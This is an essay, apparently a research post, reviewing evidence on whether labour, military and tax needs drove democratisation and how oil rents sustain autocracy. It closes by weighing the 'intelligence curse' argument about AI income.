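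Revolutions also spread ideas, so foreign unrest might have persuaded elites as well as scared them. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, schooling, war, trade and several other influences, and calculated that any missing factor would need at least 2.5 times the effect of all these combined to explain away the result. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), which covers the whole world since representative institutions began, also concludes that the poorer classes won representation by fighting for it.

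### Did rulers mean to give up power?

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) is the most serious challenge to this account. Treisman examined every democratisation between 1800 and 2015, 270 after removing doubtful cases, and asked whether the ruler had chosen it. He tested five motives: preventing revolution, recruiting soldiers, improving public services, beating a rival faction, and ending a deadlock between social groups. At least one of them probably fitted in 22 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the definition of democracy.

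In 67 to 85 percent of democratizations, a mistake by the ruler probably helped to cause the change. Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a referendum that he expected to win. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri started a war and lost it. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system, but they helped to bring it down.

Treisman classified the cases from his own reading of the sources and had to judge what each ruler could have done instead, which is easier with hindsight. A second reader using the same sources classified 14 randomly chosen cases in nearly the same way. However, a blunder explains why a ruler fell when he did, not why the opposition was strong enough to take advantage of it. Louis-Philippe of France misjudged the anger in Paris in 1848, but he lost his throne because Parisians rebelled. In up to 49 percent of the cases, democracy followed the forcible removal of the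 old rulers. Treisman's results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that rulers calmly traded rights for services, but much weaker evidence against the idea that ordinary people's power mattered.

Earlier case studies also found few deliberate concessions. Treisman reports that David Art found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in only two of 16 Western democratisations, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over the distribution of wealth in about half of 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008.

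### Schools and skilled workers

If rulers freed people to get skilled workers, employers should have pressed for schools, and schools should have spread along with rights. Von Knebel accepts that industry came to depend on educated workers in the late nineteenth century, but objects that a single factory owner gained little by supporting schooling, because its benefits took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy.

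Acemoglu and Robinson think the vote came first and schools followed. Britain committed to universal schooling in 1870, three years after many urban workers gained the vote, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent to 100 percent by 1900. But their French figures fit this sequence less well. Primary enrolment rose from 51 to 68 percent under the Second Empire, which was authoritarian for much of its existence, before the republic made schooling free and compulsory in the 1880s.

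France is closer to the usual pattern. Agustina Paglayan, in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), collected data on 109 countries over 200 years. State-controlled primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. Democratisation had little or no effect on enrolment where most children already had access to this schooling, but expanded it in the few countries where most did not.

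In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argued that many of these governments wanted obedience more than skill. In Europe and Latin America, primary schooling tended to expand after civil wars, when elites feared the masses and hoped schools would teach children to respect authority. Paglayan's results don't rule out an economic motive, since a government can want workers who are both literate and obedient. The need for skilled labour may have led to schools in many places, but it didn't reliably lead to political rights, because rulers could educate their workers without granting them.

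In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, the political scientist Carles Boix links skills to democracy through equality. The early factories of Manchester employed unskilled workers, whose poverty made universal suffrage look dangerous to the rich. The assembly lines of Detroit needed semi-skilled and skilled workers. As their wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from letting the poor vote. This helps to explain why democracy became stable in the mid-twentieth century. It explains the first extensions of the vote less well, because Britain's 1867 Reform Act gave workers a majority in every urban constituency while incomes were still very unequal.

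### Scarce labour can bring freedom or serfdom

A ruler who badly needs workers can also force them to work. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour tends to lead to forced labour. Where land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner must either pay them nearly everything they produce or stop them leaving. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working can exist together, but not all three. Russia had much empty land, and its government bound the peasants to their lords.

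The Black Death of 1347–1351 killed at least a third of Europe's people and made labour scarce almost everywhere. The English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords competed for tenants, and serfdom had nearly disappeared from England by 1500. In Poland and Prussia, however, lords later tied their peasants more tightly to the land.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers an explanation for the difference. Labour scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, so an employer gains more by forcing him to work harder. But it also gives the worker better alternatives elsewhere, so the employer gains less from coercion. Coercion can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Western Europe had more towns where a runaway could find work, while eastern lords had more success in getting the state to return those who fled.

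A ruler who needs people's labour thus has a reason to treat them well only if they can leave or resist. Machines that replaced workers would weaken the ruler's motive both to force people to work and to treat them well. They would also take away workers' alternatives, since no other employer would want them either.

### Soldiers

Rulers who needed mass armies also had to make their promises to soldiers believable. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) that citizens fight harder when they expect to share in what they are defending. An elite can promise them land or pensions, but it may break its word after the war, when it no longer needs them. Having the vote gives them reason to trust the promise, because they can then elect a government that keeps it.

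As von Knebel notes, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But war can also lead to reform by bankrupting governments, or by discrediting them when they lose. The German elite conceded democracy when its army was already collapsing, so it was hardly trying to make soldiers fight. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but democratised at the end of it, under pressure from an economic crisis, workers' protests and the example of revolution abroad. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform, while Przeworski, according to Treisman, found little or no evidence that governments extended the vote to motivate soldiers. Russia fought both world wars with enormous conscript armies, and was undemocratic for almost all of that time.

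The mass army was a product of technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that armies grew in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply millions of men. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and other precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful.

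Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. If democracy had depended on military need, it should have shown some sign of weakening in these countries when that need went away. But they still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases only test the loss of military need on its own.

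### Taxpayers

A government that cannot easily find or seize wealth has to persuade people to hand it over. English kings called parliaments largely for this reason. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that Parliament's greater power after the revolution of 1688 made the king's promises to taxpayers and lenders credible, because he could no longer raise money or cancel debts alone.

This bargain probably did more for secure property and limits on rulers than for the mass vote. The taxpayers with bargaining power were mostly landowners and merchants, who ran Parliament for well over a century before workers gained a say in it. Wider representation then led to higher taxes. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, as governments answerable to poorer voters paid for pensions, insurance and schools.

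Modern tests partly support the link between taxation and representation. Michael Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries became more democratic when they raised taxes relative to the services they provided, but not when they raised taxes relative to national income. People seem to demand a say in government when they get poor value for their taxes.

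Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports an experiment in a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government sent tax collectors to a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods, where most people had never paid a formal tax. The share of owners who paid property tax rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also became about five percentage points more likely to attend a government meeting or submit an evaluation of the government's work, an increase of nearly a third. The experiment shows that taxation can lead citizens to demand more of their government, but not that a dictator will meet those demands, and a government with oil revenue can avoid taxing its citizens much.

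### Is democracy a product of the industrial age?

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some Greek cities were nearly democratic, but only for a few generations. This record alone gives little reason to expect democracies to stay as common as they are now.

Democracy's short record is weak evidence by itself, because the forecast depends on what one compares democracy with. The European witch hunts rose and vanished within about two centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, and the state has never disappeared. Nobody has counted what share of trends that last two hundred years go on to last a thousand. Sustained economic growth is about as young as modern democracy, and few people expect it to end merely because it is new.

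The case for pessimism is stronger when it explains why democracy appeared when it did. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is land, which the poor can easily divide, so elites have much to fear from elections. Industry reduced that fear because a factory is worth little in pieces, its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, and employers have some use for the schools that voters want. It also made refusing democracy riskier by gathering people in cities, where they could riot and strike.

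Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes would lose their force, voters without jobs would depend on transfers, and employers would gain nothing from educating them. On this view, democracy belongs to a period between industrialisation and full automation. The argument is weakest on how that period began, since it implies that elites weighed the advantages and drawbacks of democracy and then chose it, which Treisman rarely found. But the argument only requires those advantages and drawbacks to have changed, whether or not elites weighed them, and strikes did matter. Along with demonstrations, they preceded the Swedish reform of 1909, and they would have achieved little if employers had not needed the strikers.

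Von Knebel also expects automation to threaten democracy, and adds that it could raise inequality until elites see elections as too expensive, and could make repression cheaper. However, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not more democratic. Libyans, for example, owned many guns but needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat from strikes, crowds and mutinous soldiers. Von Knebel's review also leaves out revolutions and concentrates on transitions that rulers led or assisted, which makes revolt look less important than it was.

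### Would the same conditions keep democracy in place?

The conditions that produce democracy do not necessarily preserve it. An elite that granted the vote out of fear may later regret it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) dropped their earlier assumption that the elite cannot take the vote back. In their model, inequality helps to create democracy but also helps to destroy it, because democracy redistributes income and so gives the rich a reason to support a coup. Very unequal countries may therefore swing back and forth between democracy and elite rule.

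Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more optimistic about democracy in rich countries. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, in 1996 dollars, and none was in a country above $10,000. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he put the yearly risk of breakdown at about 6 percent for poor democracies and close to zero for very rich ones.

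Boix gives several reasons why this protection might survive automation. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so wealthy people in wealthy countries may prefer paying higher taxes to the risks of a dictatorship. Owners of mobile assets can move them if taxes become too high, which limits what they can lose in an election. Boix expects digital know-how to be especially mobile. Elections also pressure politicians to help people harmed by new technology before those people turn against the system.

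He distinguishes quasi-automation, in which machines replace everyone except highly skilled workers, from full automation, in which nobody works. Under quasi-automation, good schools could still move many people into the jobs that remain. Under full automation, the conflict is between those who own capital and those who don't. Even under quasi-automation, he thinks AI firms might stop supporting public spending on health and education because they would employ few of the people who benefit. The firms' owners could also buy political influence. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

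He is more pessimistic about poorer countries. They could lose factories to robots in rich countries and would have less money to compensate workers who lost their jobs. Their democracies would become more fragile, and their dictatorships would be less likely to open up.

The income record offers limited reassurance because every rich democracy in it also needed a large workforce, so the data cannot separate the effect of being rich from the effect of needing workers. The record also stops in 2007. The Varieties of Democracy project has since stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although its income was well above Boix's threshold. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues finding that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but does not help it recover once the slide begins. Only about a fifth of democracies that started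 to slide avoided breakdown.

Mobile capital may not help democracy as much as Boix expects either. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, anything that lets the rich escape taxes gives them less reason to fear democracy, but it also reduces what the poor can gain from voting. The poor then have less reason to accept democracy in place of revolt. And if AI's profits came mainly from data centres and power plants, the owners could not easily move that capital abroad.

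The need for labour therefore seems to explain only a modest part of why liberal institutions arose. It gave strikers power and gave some employers a reason to pay for schools, but it also led to serfdom, and autocrats educated workers without freeing them. People's ability to rebel explains more of the spread of the vote, and the need for revenue explains more of the early limits on kings. So the third step in the argument for doubt is too simple, and replacing workers would not by itself remove everything that pushed rulers to grant rights.

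Labour may matter more for keeping democracy than it did for creating it. Twentieth-century democracies were stable partly because most voters earned good wages and businesses gained from the schools and health care that those voters wanted. If automation ended that common interest, a rich democracy would still have its courts, its elections and enough wealth to support everyone. People in a poor dictatorship would have none of these and could no longer strike to demand them.

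## What happened where governments lived on oil instead of their citizens' work?

If rulers keep liberal institutions because they need people to work and pay taxes, those institutions should do badly where oil pays for the government. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, only 2 to 3 percent of the workforce produced and distributed the oil, which brought in more than 90 percent of government revenue (Beblawi 1987, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*). Most of these states have stayed autocratic, but many have given their citizens schools, hospitals and government jobs, and have become much richer than their neighbours without oil. These cases do not settle whether income from AI would have similar effects.

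### The rentier state

A rentier state lives mainly on rents from abroad, such as oil sales, instead of taxes on what its people produce. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term roughly this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, added detail. Every economy contains some rent, so he reserved the term for countries where rent predominates and meets three conditions:

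1. The rent comes from abroad. A landlord's rent comes out of what his tenants produce, so a country cannot live on domestic rent unless somebody in it is productive. Payments from foreigners can support a country that makes little else.
2. Few people produce it, and everyone else only distributes or spends it. A country that lives on foreign tourists does not qualify, because much of its population has to work for them.
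3. The government receives it. Egyptians who worked in the Gulf sent home large sums, but the money went to their families, so it did not free the Egyptian state from its people in the same way.

Malik (2017) argues that research on the Arab economies overstates the role of oil and should define rents more widely, to include foreign aid, workers' remittances and the profits governments create by manipulating markets.

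Beblawi expected a government that lived on oil income to face few demands from its citizens. English kings had to bargain with Parliament because they needed its taxes. The Gulf rulers collected almost no taxes, so their budgets listed only spending, and citizens had less reason to ask for a say.

The rulers handed out the oil money in ways that tied people to them. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at far more than its market price. Foreign companies could sell their goods only through local agents, so one family gained the right to distribute General Motors cars and another Toyotas. Foreigners who wanted to practise a trade needed a citizen to sponsor them, and the sponsor took a share of their earnings. These privileges worked like those that hold a limited-access order together.

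### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Until 2001 the evidence for this theory came mostly from studies of single countries in the Middle East. Nearly all the governments there were autocratic, with or without oil, so it was hard to tell what difference oil made. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, therefore compared 113 countries around the world between 1971 and 1997. His main equation was:

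democracy(t) = b₁·oil + b₂·minerals + b₃·log income + b₄·Muslim share + b₅·OECD + b₆·democracy(t−5) + year constant + error

Democracy is a score from 0 to 10. Oil is fuel exports and minerals is exports of other minerals, both as percentages of national income. The OECD term marks the established rich countries of the West and Japan. Ross measured every variable on the right five years before the democracy score, to make it less likely that his results reflected an effect of democracy on oil.

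The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346. A country like Angola or Kuwait, with fuel exports worth about 45 percent of national income, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower after five years than a similar country without oil. New oil also makes a country richer, which favours democracy and offsets some of the harm. The net harm is still greater in poor countries, because the same amount of oil is a larger share of a small economy. For a country of 20 million people that finds a field yielding $10 billion a year, Ross's model implies a loss of 0.93 points if average income was $800 before the find, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

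Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect and, if anything, were associated with slightly more democracy. That fits the theory well, because farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private producers. When Ross controlled for characteristics peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent but remained.

Ross then tested three possible explanations. The first was that oil governments buy acceptance with low taxes and generous spending, and crowd out independent groups. The second was that they spend oil money on repression. The third was that oil brings wealth without modernisation, meaning the move into skilled and specialised jobs that gives workers bargaining power. For each one, he added a measure of it to the equation and checked whether the effect of oil shrank.

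| Possible reason | What Ross measured | Link with democracy | Change in the effect of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits | More democracy where the share was higher | 17% smaller |
| Generous spending | Government consumption | Less democracy where it was higher | 7% smaller |
| Few independent groups | Size of government in the economy | Less democracy where it was larger | None |
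| Repression | Military spending | Slightly less democracy where it was higher | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Size of the armed forces | Less democracy where they were larger | 7% larger |
| Little modernisation | Jobs in industry | More democracy where they were common | Unclear |
| Little modernisation | Schooling, life expectancy and city living | None | Unclear |

No single measure accounted for more than about a sixth of oil's effect. Military budgets are also a poor guide to what a government spends on secret police. Ross called these results suggestive, and they leave most of how oil protects autocrats unexplained.

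A larger problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. The monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula were monarchies before anyone drilled there. Dictatorship can also cause dependence on oil, because when a dictator ruins the rest of the economy, oil makes up a large share of what remains. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

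In their 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. They first examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose, in 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They then compared up to 163 countries with their own past and again found no harm to democracy. They concluded that the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth harms growth, democracy or both, did not hold for democracy.

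Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with them about the years before about 1980, but pointed out that for most of the period hardly any government had oil income to spend. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person, in today's terms, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few Western companies kept most of the profit. In the 1960s and 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the governments' share of the profit rose from about 50 percent to 98 percent by 1974.

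When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to differ before and after about 1980, they found that it harmed democracy in the later period, even though they still compared countries with their own past. Before 1980, oil producers and other countries had become democratic at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries with more than $500 of oil income per person. This also explains what Haber and Menaldo saw in their 53 countries. Oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy.

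The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the loss was 4.7 points. Oil explained only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy among oil producers after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average autocracies, which oil seems to keep from becoming democratic, with existing democracies, which it seems to affect little.

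The nationalisations are a natural explanation for the change, since they met Beblawi's condition that the government must receive the rent, but Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove it. Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, and the 1980s brought a wave of democratisation that would have exposed any difference between countries. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* found that governments were more likely to nationalise when prices were high and political institutions were weak, so some of the countries whose rulers captured the most oil money may have had poor prospects for democracy anyway.

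Oil discoveries offer a cleaner test, because a government cannot choose how much oil lies under its territory. *More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) used the dates and sizes of discoveries to estimate oil's effect on democracy. Finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years. The effect was larger where the oil was high-quality and cheap to extract. However, companies decide where to explore, so discoveries are not purely a matter of luck, and very few countries have found close to 100 billion barrels.

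Tsui's estimates became less precise when he measured oil per person instead of in total. This fits less well with the idea that rulers use oil money to buy off their citizens, because the same sum is worth less to each person in a larger population. It fits better with the idea that rulers fight harder to keep power when they have more oil wealth to lose.

Oil has not always helped dictators. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. He argues that this is because the rich fear democracy less when the state can pay the poor from oil revenue instead of taxing the rich. This matters more in Latin America than in the Gulf because Latin America is very unequal. Ross's finding about other minerals has held up less well than his finding about oil. By 2014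 he and Andersen were citing newer studies in which only oil made democratisation rarer.

### Why pay citizens whose work the state hardly needs?

Rentier-state theory predicts that rulers with oil will treat their people generously to keep them quiet. Other theories predict that these rulers will neglect their people, because an educated and healthy population adds little to oil income and might cause trouble. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes at length, point out that both happen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler throughout those years. Both countries were desperately poor when those rulers took power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from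 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the money.

Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt explains the difference. All else being equal, they expect a ruler with oil to keep the money for himself and a few allies, but to build schools and clinics when that threat is credible. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a Marxist rebellion in the south, backed from across the border, and he spent heavily on public services as well as on the war.

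In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of why elites extend the vote, an elite that buys off a revolt has to tax itself, and it stops paying when the danger passes. Gulf rulers could buy off opposition with money from oil sales abroad, and they have kept paying for decades after the original threats faded. Taking away a government job tends to make an enemy, and new threats keep appearing. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in pay, housing and benefits.

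The number of citizens matters too. Kuwait could offer nearly every citizen a government job. Nigeria relied on oil exports to a similar degree in the early 1990s, but had far too many people to do the same.

Schooling was partly another benefit that the Gulf states gave their citizens. Rulers also had their own reasons to provide it, because they needed officials and officers they could trust. Many autocrats elsewhere built schools to teach obedience. But the Gulf states did not school people mainly to profit from their work. Beblawi wrote that civil servants often saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

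Foreigners did much of the productive work instead. They now make up nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates and about two-thirds of those in Kuwait. They built the cities and staffed the shops, hospitals and homes, but they could rarely become citizens and had no vote or share in the oil money. Beblawi observed that as oil income rose in the 1970s, governments made it harder for foreign workers to change jobs. Citizenship had become valuable because it brought a share of the oil money, which existing citizens did not want to divide among more people.

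The Gulf governments were therefore generous to citizens, whose work they hardly needed, while denying rights to migrants, whose work they needed badly. As with serfdom, being needed for work did not by itself bring rights. Migrants who depend on one sponsor have few other options, and the state can deport any who organise a strike. Citizens are harder to deport, and they have relatives in the army, the police and the ruling families.

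The reliance on migrants also limits the comparison between oil states and a fully automated economy. Gulf rulers replaced their citizens' labour with that of foreigners, so they still needed workers. If machines could do the work, those foreigners would lose their jobs too.

### Oil and growth

Oil has had different effects on how rich countries are, how steadily they grow and how much new technology they invent. Much of the argument about whether oil harms growth comes from confusing being rich with growing steadily.

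Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner started the modern debate in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995). They found that countries whose resource exports were large relative to national income around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades than otherwise similar countries. One explanation is "Dutch disease", in which oil exports push up the value of a country's currency, so its other exports become too expensive for foreigners and its factories close.

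Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik thought that the harm from resource income depended on institutions. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) describes entrepreneurs who can either produce something or try to grab a share of that income. Where the law is weak, grabbing pays better, so new resource income draws talented people out of production and can leave the country poorer. The same people stay in business if the law is strong enough to make grabbing pay badly, and the resource then adds to the country's income.

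They tested this with data on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. Their measure of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government will break its contracts. The result was:

effect of resource exports on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is in percentage points of growth, for resource exports equal to the whole of national income. A more realistic rise in resource exports, worth a tenth of national income, has a tenth of that effect. It lowers annual growth by 0.66 percentage points in a country whose institutions score 0.5, and raises it by about 0.1 points in a country with a perfect score of 1. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93 (14.34 ÷ 15.40), which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

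The exact threshold deserves little trust, because the ratings date from the 1980s, when much of the growth they are supposed to explain had already happened, and experts may rate a country's institutions higher when its economy is doing well. None of the five ratings concerns elections. If the result is right, honest administration and secure property protect growth, and an autocracy could in principle provide both.

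Later research questioned whether oil had done any harm. Growth since 1970 is a misleading measure for a country that struck oil before then, because it leaves out the boom that made the country rich. Suppose oil had made one country three times as rich as its neighbour by 1970, and its income then grew by 1 percent a year while the neighbour's grew by 2 percent. A study of growth between 1970 and 1990 would count the oil country as a failure, even though it would still be about two and a half times as rich in 1990.

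Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad made this argument in *The Elusive Curse of Oil* (2009). They compared levels of income instead of growth rates and found that countries with more oil were richer. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2015), Brock Smith looked at countries that first became resource producers after 1950 and compared their incomes before and after production began. Income per person rose and stayed higher in the long run, mainly in developing countries.

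Oil has usually made countries richer, and there is little sign that it made them poorer in the long run. In *Oil countries*, Paldam and Saadaoui (2025) put average income in the oil countries of the Middle East and North Africa at 3.9 times that of the other countries there. The ratio was 5.2 in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.4 in Latin America. They also found that 18 large exporters, nearly all of them past or present members of the oil cartel OPEC, had grown marginally faster than other countries since 1950.

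Countries whose governments lived on oil have not grown steadily. Paldam and Saadaoui found that the incomes of oil countries followed the price of oil, and that Venezuela had not grown since the early 1950s. In the United Arab Emirates, income per person fell by more than half between 1980 and 2010, according to World Bank figures. The economy grew over those years, but the population grew much faster as migrants arrived, so the fall exaggerates any loss to citizens.

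Some of the trouble came from governments that preferred control to efficiency. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014) found that oil industries became significantly less productive after nationalisation. The rulers still gained, because they now received nearly all of the profit.

Oil money also protected people from their business mistakes. In the early 1980s, Kuwaitis speculated wildly on an unofficial stock market, the Souk al-Manakh, and paid with cheques dated months ahead. The market collapsed in 1982 when some people tried to cash the cheques early. The government had already rescued the official stock market in the 1970s, and now it compensated "small" investors, who included anyone owed up to $6.75 million.

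The OPEC countries were also slower to reform their markets. Between about 1985 and 2010, many poor and middle-income countries freed theirs, and their gap with the West on an index of economic freedom shrank from more than 2 points out of 10 to about 1.2. The OPEC countries only partly joined in, and Paldam and Saadaoui suggest that these countries felt no need to. Liberalisation is painful at first, and a government with oil revenue can put it off. This supports, at least for markets, the fifth step in the argument for doubt, that a ruler who needs his people's work less has less reason to keep or build liberal institutions.

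Oil states provide little evidence on whether a closed country could match a free one at inventing. Six monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula have become about as rich as the average Western country by selling oil that foreigners had learned to find and use, and they bought their cars, medicines and power stations from abroad. Their wealth shows that a country can reach the income of advanced economies without growing through its own inventions, as long as other countries do the inventing and want its oil.

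### Four countries and what they had before the oil

| | Before the oil money | Politics since | What citizens received | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Democracy with honest officials | Democracy | A large welfare state and a savings fund | High and fairly steady |
| Kuwait | Emirate whose ruler relied on merchants | Emirate; the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024 | Government jobs and cheap services | High, but tied to the oil price |
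| United Arab Emirates | Separate emirates | Federation of emirates | Government jobs and cheap services | High, with big swings |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | The same dictatorship | Very little | A boom, then a long decline |

Norway had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, long before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in The Intelligence Curse, says it also had an effective civil service, sound courts and a press that monitored both. The government put the oil money into a fund that is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

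Kuwait's ruler once depended on the merchants for revenue. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal which found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. The merchants received contracts and sales agencies but lost influence. Kuwait had an elected parliament for most of the period after 1963, which makes it freer than its neighbours, but the emir could close it.

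The United Arab Emirates has combined closed politics with fairly open trade. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla argues that the Gulf economies have moved beyond oil and rent altogether. The Belfer Center (2026) instead describes a productive economy in the region as a distant dream, but warns against underestimating how long the present system could last.

Equatorial Guinea began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s, when Teodoro Obiang had already ruled for more than a decade. The country's income per person briefly approached that of some European countries. Few people received any of the oil money, and income per person fell by more than half once the oil began to run out.

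In all four countries, the political system after the oil resembled the one before it. Paldam and Saadaoui found the same thing more widely. All six Arabian monarchies in their study were monarchies before the oil and still are. They also estimated that about half of the extra corruption in Middle Eastern oil states came from the oil itself, and the rest was left over from when these countries were poor. They call this estimate crude, and it comes from only 18 countries.

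In a larger study cited in The Intelligence Curse, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) also found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is a weaker example than it looks, however, because its government has always needed its citizens to work and pay taxes. Oil provides only about 30 percent of government revenue, and fuel exports made up 13 percent of national income in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Norway's record shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what would happen if the government could live on the windfall alone.

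Botswana comes closer to a real test. Its exports of diamonds and other minerals were worth 35 percent of its national income in 1995, the highest share in Ross's list of mineral exporters. It had held elections since 1966, a few years before large-scale diamond mining began, and it remained democratic while becoming one of the fastest-growing countries in the world. Its democracy was young and its people were poor when mining began, so a country may not need a long history of elections and wealth to stay democratic while relying on mineral income. But Botswana is only one case, and it relied on diamonds rather than oil, so it cannot settle the question.

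Oil income seems to help autocrats stay in power, and it lets them put off economic reform. Autocrats who feared a revolt often paid their people generously, but the payments are a ruler's choice. Citizens kept much control over the money only where they could already remove the government. So a country's institutions when the income arrives seem to matter more than the income itself, although nobody has measured how much more. The countries that did best also still needed most of their citizens to work.

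## Is income from AI like income from oil?

If AI and robots did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from an industry that employs few people, as Kuwait does from oil. In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that such a government would have as little reason as an oil state to invest in its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that a government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on the AI's owners. That government would differ from Kuwait's, but the owners might use their bargaining power only for their own benefit.

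### The intelligence curse

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and large companies look after people for two reasons. People earn them money, as taxpayers and workers, and people can threaten their power, by voting or revolting.
2. The first reason explains much of what governments do for their citizens. Schools, roads, reliable courts, free speech and unemployment benefits make people more productive, so the state gets its money back in taxes.
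3. AI comes to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people.
4. Companies stop hiring, and the state lives on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
5. Money spent on schools no longer comes back as tax revenue, while money spent on power plants and data centres does.
6. So governments spend less on people, who have lost their wages and can no longer threaten to strike.

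Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil will eventually run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. AI doesn't run out and keeps improving, and it could replace the officials and soldiers that oil states still need. Competition between countries could also discourage governments from taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, because a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't.

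Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that somebody still has to pay the teachers. Parents without wages can't pay them, and a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so.

AI would also make skilled work easier to buy. Today even a rich government can struggle to get good work done, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often have plans of their own. If the best engineer were an AI system, anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of it. A ruler would then have less reason to make the country attractive to talented people.

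A government that no longer relies on its citizens' work for revenue won't necessarily neglect them. Gulf rulers hardly needed their citizens' work and still gave them schools and salaries, partly from fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last, since an autocrat with AI surveillance and armed drones could detect and defeat nearly any uprising. They are more hopeful about strong democracies, where voters could keep control of the income from AI, as Norwegians did with the income from oil.

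### Gradual disempowerment

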